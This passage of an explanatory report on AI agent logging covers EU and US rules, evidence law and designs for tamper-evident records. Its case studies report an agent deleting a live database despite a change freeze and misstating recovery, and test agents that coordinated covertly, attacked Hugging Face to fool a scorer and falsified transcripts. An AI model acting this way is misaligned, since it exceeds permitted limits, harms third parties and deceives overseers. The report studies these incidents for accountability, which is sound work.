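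None of these articles requires tamper-evident logs, a copy held by an outsider, or a record of who has changed the log. A provider could apparently comply with an ordinary text file that its administrators can edit. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised outsiders, which may include attacks on their logs, but it does not address changes a provider makes to its own files. The Act also allows fines for giving authorities incorrect information, but these fines, like the American shredding law, depend on someone discovering the falsification. The logging rules are closer to the "appropriate systems and controls" that the SEC rejected than to a result an examiner can test.

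Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. In 2025, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the full-draft stage, when national standards bodies vote on it. The European standards that providers were supposed to follow ran late, which was one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.

### Later start dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, 2026, postponed the start of the logging duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I.

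Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, so a company that sells the first copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling the same system for years without meeting the logging rules. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

The same regulation gives more power to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office directly supervises some AI systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to keep any data that the office considers necessary for checking compliance. It can also inspect the company's premises, copy its records and seal them during the inspection. A company that obstructs an inspection ordered by a formal decision can face daily penalties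 of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The office could use these powers to stop a company from deleting logs once it suspects a problem, but it cannot use them to recover logs deleted before then.

### Reporting incidents and preserving the system

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. The deadline depends on the kind of harm, and a provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists separate deadlines for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Three American states have passed laws on large developers of such models, and California's and New York's deadlines appear below with the European ones.

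| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2, 2025 |
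| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

The EU postponed the definition of a high-risk system but left the start date of Article 73 unchanged. The reporting duty has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it probably covers few or no systems until December 2027. The European Commission also missed its August 2025 deadline for guidance and was still collecting comments on a draft that November.

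Under Article 73, all these deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A company that never reads its logs may never become aware of it, and no article requires the company to compare its logs routinely with other records.

Article 73 also protects the AI system as evidence. A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects thousands of applicants. Its provider would normally want to correct the model quickly, but if it overwrote the faulty version, nobody could rerun the rejected applications to find out what went wrong. The provider only has to inform the authorities, not get their permission or wait for them to take a copy. The rule covers changes to the system and does not mention the logs.

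California's SB 53 is unusual because it treats some deception by an AI model as a reportable incident in itself. Developers must report when a model deceives them to evade their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer would usually need a detailed log to recognise such an incident, but the law does not require one. It relies more on safety plans that developers must publish and on protection for employees who report dangers.

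Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Auditors need the original logs to test a developer's statements, because with only summaries they have to trust the people who wrote them.

Governments can also set terms as customers. In 2026 the US General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for federal agencies, drafted a contract clause, 552.239-7001, with terms on AI logs. A contract can give the buyer access to logs without an incident or a court order, and the supplier has to agree if it wants the sale. But the contract covers only systems the government buys, and members of the public harmed by those systems could not normally enforce it.

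### Is a company's log evidence?

American courts generally accept routine business records as evidence, even when the business offers them in its own defence. A company needs accurate records to pay its staff and bill its customers, and it makes most entries before anyone knows there will be a dispute. An automatic log also doesn't rely on an employee to remember the event or decide how to describe it. On this view, it would be unreasonable to dismiss a log merely because the company's own computer wrote it.

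However, the company chose the software, decided what it would record and can usually change the resulting log. Horizon's audit data was generally accurate, yet it could attribute a Fujitsu employee's transaction to a subpostmaster. The harness that Dai and colleagues tested wrote false entries that passed every cryptographic check. An injured person who receives such a log has only the company's word that the software worked properly and recorded everything relevant.

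In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use an engine driver's accident statement as a business record. The driver had given the railway the statement after a train hit a car at a level crossing, and he died before the trial. The court reasoned that the railway had taken the statement mainly for use in litigation and did not need it to run trains. Under that distinction, a log that an AI agent writes during normal work is more like a payroll record, while an incident report that a company's lawyers write afterward is more like the driver's statement.

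This makes the routine log better evidence than the report, but until a record outside the company's control supports the log, there is only the company's word that it is accurate and complete.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Logs of AI systems often contain names, addresses, medical questions and private messages. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data, for example when it no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The company can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. So it can probably refuse to erase a log for as long as the AI Act requires it to keep that log. After that it needs another reason, and Article 17 makes no exception for append-only logs.

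Erasure is a technical problem for a hash chain, because removing a customer's name changes the entry and breaks every later link. One solution is to destroy an encryption key and leave the log alone:

1. The software creates a separate key for each customer and stores it outside the log.
2. It encrypts the customer's personal details, writes them to the log in that form, and calculates the chain from the encrypted entry.
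3. If the customer makes a valid request for erasure, the operator destroys every copy of that customer's key.
4. The encrypted details stay in the log, so the chain still verifies, but nobody can read them.

For the $400 refund, the shop could encrypt the customer's name and address but leave the amount readable. An auditor could then still find the wrong refund after the customer had asked for erasure. The shop would also have to delete the customer's details from its order database, or someone could use the order number to identify the customer.

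Destroying an encryption key may not always count as erasing the data under the GDPR, because a forgotten backup of the key or a future method of breaking the encryption would make the data readable again. The operator could also destroy a key to hide a failure and claim that it was protecting privacy. To make that harder, it could log each destruction with the request that led to it and require approval from someone outside the team responsible for the system.

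In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, preserving evidence conflicted with protecting users' privacy. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's output and were concerned that OpenAI was deleting relevant conversations. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it, but now had to keep many of these chats indefinitely. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or business customers with zero-retention contracts.

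OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to huge numbers of people uninvolved in the lawsuit. The publishers argued that nobody could search deleted chats for copies of their articles. Both were right, and a smaller sample might have met most of the publishers' needs with less harm to privacy. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, though OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved under the order. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. If an operator erased data by destroying keys, an order like the one from May 2025 would presumably require it to keep the keys as well.

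## Recording what AI agents do

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but after nine days of work it deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles, according to SaaStr. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the feature anyway and it worked, as described in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

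Anyone could have checked the agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable. Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Two months before the incident, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had explained that Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, typically kept up to seven days of their history. That history did not depend on anything the agent said, so it could be used to check whether the data was recoverable. But if Lemkin had believed the agent for more than a week, the history needed to recover the data might no longer have been available.

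SaaStr accused the agent of lying, but also wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have guessed. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent said it made the deletion because it panicked when database queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible confession whether or not it describes what happened.

A good record would have shown which command ran and on which database. Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared a single database. The record would also have shown whether any software checked the command against the freeze on changes. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the entry for that check would have been blank. To find out why the agent called recovery impossible, an investigator would also need a record of the documents and tool results the agent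 had when it wrote the message.

Replit has since given agents a separate development database. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can restore a live database to any point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but investigators still need a record of what it did. Three research groups published designs for such records in 2026.

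### Approvals and waivers in the same log

The January 2026 design by Ojewale and colleagues follows a model from training to release and daily use. Software reports technical events automatically, such as a finished training run or a change to the model's standing instructions. People add three kinds of entry themselves:

- An *approval* gives permission for a step, such as releasing a new version.
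- A *waiver* allows an exception to the normal controls, under stated conditions or for a limited time.
- An *attestation* is a statement that someone vouches for, for example that the company has a licence for its training data.

Each of these entries includes the name of the person responsible, the reason, and the identifiers of the model or deployment it covers.

Suppose the shop in the earlier example requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $100. On Friday the head of customer service waives the rule for a busy weekend. On Saturday an engineer changes the agent's instructions, and on Sunday the agent refunds $400 for a $40 kettle. If one log records all this, an investigator can quickly see who waived the rule and that the agent had new instructions.

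Because the entries share a format, software can enforce rules such as requiring approval before any release. Companies that don't want to share their logs can publish signed references to particular entries. A hospital could then confirm which version of a model its supplier had approved without seeing the supplier's training records.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small program to demonstrate the design. It links the entries in an ordinary hash chain, and for stronger protection they suggest adding signatures or an outside time-stamping service. They leave the study of how auditors would use such a log to future work.

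Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that the design records events in a model's life, such as training and release, but not an agent's tool calls, retries and handovers.

### Five conditions for an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor should be able to give, which covers what action was taken and in what context, whether it followed a particular rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part of the verdict depends on one condition.

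| Condition | Question for the auditor | What the refund log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The amount, order and card, not just "refund issued" |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every field that a refund rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the customer's request to the payment |
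| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Protection against later changes |

A log can include every action but leave out the details an auditor needs to reconstruct them. Suppose an agent makes 100 refunds and the log lists all of them, but records only the time of each. To reconstruct a refund, an auditor would also need the amount, the order and the card. Nian and colleagues would score this log at 100% for coverage and 25% for fidelity, which is the share of necessary fields the log preserves.

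Logs should cover every stage of an action, including blocked attempts, because an action that looks harmless on its own can have a suspicious history. Suppose an agent tries to refund $400, the software blocks it, and the agent then makes four refunds of $100, none of which needs approval. A log of completed payments would show four ordinary refunds but omit the blocked attempt, which reveals that the agent got around the rule.

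Responsibility can also be hard to trace. If another company's currency plug-in multiplied the price by ten, a log that names only the refund agent would lead investigators to the wrong program. When several agents work together, someone has to combine their records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns this task to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

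### Why one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

Nian and colleagues classify an action as complying with a rule, violating it, or impossible to judge from the record. They prove that leaving out a single field can make an action impossible to judge, however many events the log contains.

If refunds over $100 need a supervisor's approval but the log has no field for approvals, the log can't show whether an agent that refunded $400 followed the rule. The log would be identical whether or not a supervisor had approved the refund.

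Zhao's proof about missing entries works in the same way, but here the log may contain every refund the agent made and still lack the field that records approval. More entries of the same kind would not help, and nobody can add the field afterward unless the information survives somewhere else. A $40 refund can still be checked, because it complies whether or not anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues' formal version is stricter and counts a rule as undecidable whenever a required field is missing.

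Designers should write the rules before the log format. This works only for rules that a machine can check, such as "refunds over $100 need approval." Nian and colleagues leave rules that a machine can't check, such as "treat customers fairly," as an open problem.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a four-level scale:

- **Level 0:** people can change entries without detection.
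- **Level 1:** the log is append-only, but no cryptography links the entries.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures also let outsiders check the entries.

The scale ranks techniques without accounting for who controls the keys and copies. An operator that holds its own signing key can rewrite a Level 3 log and sign it again, so a Level 2 log may be safer if an outside witness has a copy of its latest link. Upgrading also doesn't verify earlier entries. If the shop starts signing its log in June, the signatures can't show whether someone edited the May entries before then.

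### Checking actions before they happen

Nian and colleagues use results from Aegis, a program some of them wrote, to find out whether good records slow agents down. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It writes a signed, chained entry in every case. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

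One method, tested for cases where the logs are gone, gives each agent's writing a faint statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the right records can then estimate which agent wrote which passage of a shared document. With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. In a separate test without agent names, it identified the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods tested.

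If the shop lost its logs, this method might show whether the refund agent or another agent wrote "$40 refunded". It could not show whether anyone approved the $400, and it works only if the operator has set up the patterns beforehand.

The researchers produced all these results with their own tools and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. Their scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of them related to tool misuse. They take these weaknesses as a sign that the projects are also poorly prepared for audits, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

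### Eight fields for a $400 refund

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler et al., September 2026) specifies eight fields to record for each action. The table shows these fields for the refund, on a day when the shop's approval rule is in force.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | The agent proposes to refund $400 on order 8812. |
| Policy evaluation | Refund rule, version 3: over $100, ask a supervisor. |
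| Human approval | A supervisor approved at 2:06 p.m. The approval screen read "Refund for order 8812, damaged kettle". |
| Execution | The refund tool told the payment system to pay $400 to the customer's card. |
| Effects | The payment system replied that it had paid $400. |
| Context provenance | The agent had read the order record (the entry includes its hash) and was working on the live system. |
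| Code provenance | Hashes identify the versions of the agent software and the refund tool. |
| Delegation provenance | A reception agent passed on the request, with authority for this order only. |

An investigator can find two mistakes here. The order record gives the kettle's price as $40, but the agent proposed $400, so the error arose before the refund tool ran. If the agent had proposed $40 and the tool had sent $400, the tool would be at fault. The second mistake is that the approval screen left out the amount, which the supervisor needed to catch the error. If the log had recorded only "approved by supervisor", the supervisor would have looked careless.

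For the Replit deletion, the context field would have shown that the database was live, and the policy field would have shown whether any rule prohibited deleting it.

The eight fields leave out some information an investigator may want. They describe actions, so the recorder logs the agent's closing message, "$40 refunded", only if the agent sends it through a tool the recorder covers. The fields also don't explicitly include the language model's exact version or settings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping both, along with the model's complete input, so that investigators can rerun the incident and test what caused it.

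### A fingerprint for each batch

The flight recorder links its events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, usually of 100 in the tests. It builds a Merkle tree for each batch. If M_t is the tree head for batch t, the recorder calculates the batch's fingerprint like this:

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the recorder joins the values end to end before hashing them. R_{t-1} is the fingerprint of the previous batch, or a string of zeros for the first batch.

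If the $400 refund is in batch 2, changing it to $40 changes M₂, R₂ and every later fingerprint. If someone deletes the whole batch, R₃ no longer matches the remaining records, because the recorder used R₂ to calculate R₃.

As with any chain, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, so the recorder publishes each one somewhere the operator doesn't control. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers store and check, for the same purpose as Haber and Stornetta's newspaper notice. The recorder posts only the 32-byte fingerprint and a link to the previous one, so the blockchain entry reveals nothing about the customer.

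A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that two companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a transparency log or a time-stamping service. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on anyone to trust. The shop and its payment company could avoid needing a blockchain by naming a witness in their contract.

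Publishing a fingerprint also doesn't force the operator to hand over the entries it was computed from. A court would know that a batch existed and could check any copy it received, but the operator could still claim to have lost the data. To prevent that, someone else needs to hold a copy of the encrypted entries.

### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on runs generated by a program. These had up to 10,000 tool calls, including file changes, database queries and approvals, and the speed tests were repeated 30 times. They also replayed five real records from the programming harness SWE-agent, but these contained only 38 events.

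| Measure | Plain log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Time within which 99% of events finished | 31 microseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Planted edits and deletions detected | 0% | 100% |
| Conflicting versions of the log detected | 0% | 100% |

Recording took longest when the recorder closed a batch and signed the batch's fingerprint, a step an operator could run in the background. At 512 bytes per event, a million events would take up about half a gigabyte, less than many phones use for a few minutes of video.

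Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures combine measurements on a test network with assumed fees and currency prices. Larger batches cost less but give the operator longer to rewrite an event before its fingerprint is published. At one event per second, the operator has up to 100 seconds with batches of 100 events and up to about 17 minutes with batches of 1,000.

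The perfect detection rates are unsurprising, because every planted change altered a hash and a correctly written program should have caught them all. The results for individual parts of the design are more informative. A hash chain alone missed changes to the last event, because no later entry depended on it, and only the published fingerprints exposed conflicting versions of the log.

The recorder also made searching easier. In one test, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. A search of the recorder's policy field returned only the relevant entry. But the researchers staged the incident and chose the questions themselves, and a plain text file is a weak baseline.

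Speed and storage are therefore poor reasons not to keep a proper log. It is less clear whether a recorder misses entries when thousands of agents use it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* treats this as a separate question from whether the log is immutable.

### Where the recorder should sit

Bindschaedler and colleagues promise to protect only events that reach the recorder. A missing batch breaks the sequence of fingerprints, but nothing shows that an event was never added to its batch. Where the recorder sits therefore matters at least as much as its cryptography.

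The easiest place to record an agent's actions is on its own computer, within the program that runs it, but this is also the least secure. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents write to a simple log file, which a malicious add-on can overwrite. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found in a 2026 preprint that current agents can alter their own traces. Operating systems have long had partial remedies, such as letting only certain programs write to a log and marking the file as append-only. These would stop the agent and its add-ons from altering the log, but not an operator who controls the computer.

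A better place to record actions is a gateway on a separate machine, between the agent and its tools. The shop could give the payment system's password only to the gateway, so that the agent could not make a refund any other way. The gateway should record the intent before it sends the instruction, and the effect when the reply arrives. If something crashes in between, an unfinished entry remains to prompt an investigation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* similarly favours recording events as they happen over reconstructing them when the job is finished.

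A gateway can still miss some of what an agent does. If a tool lets the agent run its own programs, a single entry may cover a script that changes a thousand files. Agents can also find routes that nobody planned. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

The operator might also switch off or replace the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running it on hardware that lets outsiders verify which software it has loaded, much as Apple does with its AI servers. They haven't built this, and it would not reveal actions taken outside the gateway.

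The system that receives an instruction often has the best evidence of its effect. Neon's database history was more reliable than the Replit agent's account of what happened, and the payment company's records show how much it paid. But neither record would normally show what the agent had meant to do or who had approved it. An operator therefore needs the gateway's log to explain the action and the receiver's record to check that explanation.

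### Who should hold the keys

The agent should not have the keys that the recorder uses to sign or read entries. The people who run the agent should not have the signing keys either, because they could use them to replace an embarrassing entry. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites two long-standing controls from NIST's security catalogue, which call for dividing such duties among different people and for protecting audit information from unauthorised changes.

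In a small company the same few people may run everything, and even in a large one the log team and the agent team report to the same chief executive. Separate keys make a cover-up harder because more people have to cooperate. If they all cooperate, only a fingerprint of the log held outside the company would expose the cover-up.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log is a valuable target for thieves, because it may contain personal data and details of the agent's access rights. The flight recorder therefore encrypts each event separately. It uses a master secret to calculate a key for each batch of events, and the batch key to calculate a key for each event. If an auditor needs the records of three refunds out of a thousand, the operator can hand over three event keys, and the auditor can't use them to work out the others. Anyone who gets a batch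 key, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

This arrangement makes it harder to erase one customer's data. Destroying the key to a single event achieves nothing, because the operator can recalculate that key from the batch key, and the batch key from the master secret. A shop that expects erasure requests would do better with the separate customer keys described earlier.

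The operator also decides whether to hand over any key. It could deposit a copy of the master secret with an outside auditor or a lawyer, who would release event keys under agreed conditions. The operator could then no longer block an investigation by claiming to have lost the secret. However, the outsider could read everything, unless the operator splits the secret so that two outsiders have to act together.

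### Whether to record the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and designers of agent logs disagree about whether to record it. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may expose private information or trade secrets, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to store it.

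Ezell and colleagues make the best case for keeping an agent's written reasoning in the log. They discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot may have mistaken those instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. The two failures need different fixes, but a list of Copilot's actions would look the same for both. Its written reasoning might show which one occurred.

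However, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite evidence that training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An operator that trains its agents to produce innocent-looking reasoning may therefore be unable to detect cheating from the reasoning in its logs.

The reasonable course is to keep the reasoning but treat it as a lead. If the refund agent wrote "the customer paid $400", an investigator would know to check whether it had misread the order, but would still need the order record and the payment to prove the error. Reasoning also needs stricter protection than the list of actions, so an operator could encrypt it under its own keys, open it only after an incident, and delete it sooner.

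Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a standard period, extending it if someone opens an investigation, and setting a longer period from the start for agents that do risky work such as making purchases. In 2025 Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, with up to two years for conversations that broke its rules. Thirty days would have been enough for Lemkin, who discovered the deletion almost at once. The agent's reasoning might have suggested whether it had looked for a way to restore the data before saying that was impossible, but a list of the documents it had opened would have been better evidence.

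## What investigators could establish after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to exploit it to capture a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of their tasks were probably impossible. On July 8 some agents began leaving messages for each other in an internal store of software packages, and about 1,200 eventually used it as a message board. Around 700 joined the attack, which compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. By then the agents could already calculate the flags, and OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts to see how a flag had been obtained. According to METR's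 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way.

OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs, including their written reasoning, so investigators had far more evidence than the subpostmasters did. The investigators still could not establish everything, and they depended on OpenAI for nearly all their evidence.

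### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, agreed to investigate on July 29, eight days after OpenAI publicly admitted its agents' role. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits and published their report on August 26. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

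The agreement listed seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack and its plans to prevent another one. It also left out a July 19 break-in in which agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long. They pieced together the board's 1.2 million entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could repeat a task to test an explanation of what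 had gone wrong.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that contributed in less obvious ways. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI agent found the author for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

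OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had used a simple search, much like one they had proposed, for ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the message board. From a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six only to the agent that posted them, and they could not trace the last one. In most of the six cases, the transcript had ended too early or had lost a stretch when the agent's computer reset.

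METR concludes that the agents in this set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 is too small to support a much more precise claim, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

The test worked because it started from a record other than the transcripts, as Zhao's proof about missing entries requires. But the two records were not fully independent. OpenAI held both, and its agents had gained administrator access to the package store before the company copied the message board on July 20. METR found no sign that the copy was unreliable but could not rule that out. The test also could not count messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the messages sent through the package store, which METR considers plausible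 but did not check closely.

### Estimating when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover them all with the time and computing power available. Without times, the investigators could not tell which discovery had led to which, so they estimated them:

1. They searched for moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for instance from its computer's clock or the date on a web server's reply.
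2. They spread the agent's steps evenly between two such moments. If an agent saw 2:00 at step 100 and 2:10 at step 120, they dated step 110 to 2:05.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and predicting each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. However, known times tend to cluster, so most of these predictions were easy. They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, ten with a clock reading and ten that fell between readings. The clock readings were correct to within a few seconds, and the estimates for the other ten were correct to within a few minutes.

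Estimated times could be off by hours where clock readings were sparse or near the beginning or end of a run, and the worst prediction was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to put the main stages of the attack in order, but not to determine which of two agents acted first within the same few minutes. If OpenAI had stored a time with each action, no one would have needed to estimate the times.

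Even with reliable timestamps, investigators could not explain why many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 1:30 a.m. on July 12. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was.

### What they took on trust

OpenAI assured the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had deposited a fingerprint of each transcript with an outside witness in July, the investigators could have checked that assurance themselves.

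The investigators also relied on OpenAI's account of the days before July 7. They saw only one transcript from that period, and OpenAI told them they were missing no critical steps from it. On July 6, OpenAI had switched to a new version of the package store, which cleared the message board that agents were using at the time. OpenAI separately reports that it preserved the old version's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist.

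Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators caught these errors but expect that others remain, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) raises the same doubt. AI reviewers of logs often make mistakes even when they have no connection to the case.

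Readers of METR's report have to trust it in turn, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. METR states that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some editing decisions. METR stands by its findings, but readers cannot compare the published report with earlier drafts.

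### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covers events since the spring and explains how the agents broke into each system, whereas METR focuses on how the agents behaved and worked together.

The findings most useful for accountability concern the warnings that OpenAI missed. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the package store. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the store. Incident responders then investigated a break-in to the store but still did not recognise the importance of the messages, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI's systems had therefore recorded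 the behaviour, and employees had seen it, two weeks before the attack.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says its current monitoring, which examines agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Because its agreement with METR excluded the company's response, the public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the tests.

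OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It made the connection after finding Hugging Face passwords and access codes among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, and its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server. These matches are strong evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, because the two companies had recorded the details separately.

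The two reports disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR says the agents could already calculate the answers and wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. METR's explanation is more convincing because it quotes the agents' reasoning, although AI reviewers found many of the passages it relied on. The disagreement matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would not stop an agent that can already calculate them.

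The METR and OpenAI reports also differ on the state of the records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, while OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The reports may be referring to different logs, but neither makes this clear, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and any code or real messages. METR says the instructions made clear that only the intended vulnerability counted. Without the text, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI also told the agents to stay away from other people's computers.

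### An investigation without inside access

OpenAI agents also caused trouble in separate incidents between March and September 2026, while searching public websites for data. One of their targets was the Australian health statistics service described earlier. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours investigating these incidents for Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, using only public data (*Rogue Agents Investigation*, 2026). The agents targeted 55 websites and collected mostly public information, according to Smalley (*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, 2026).

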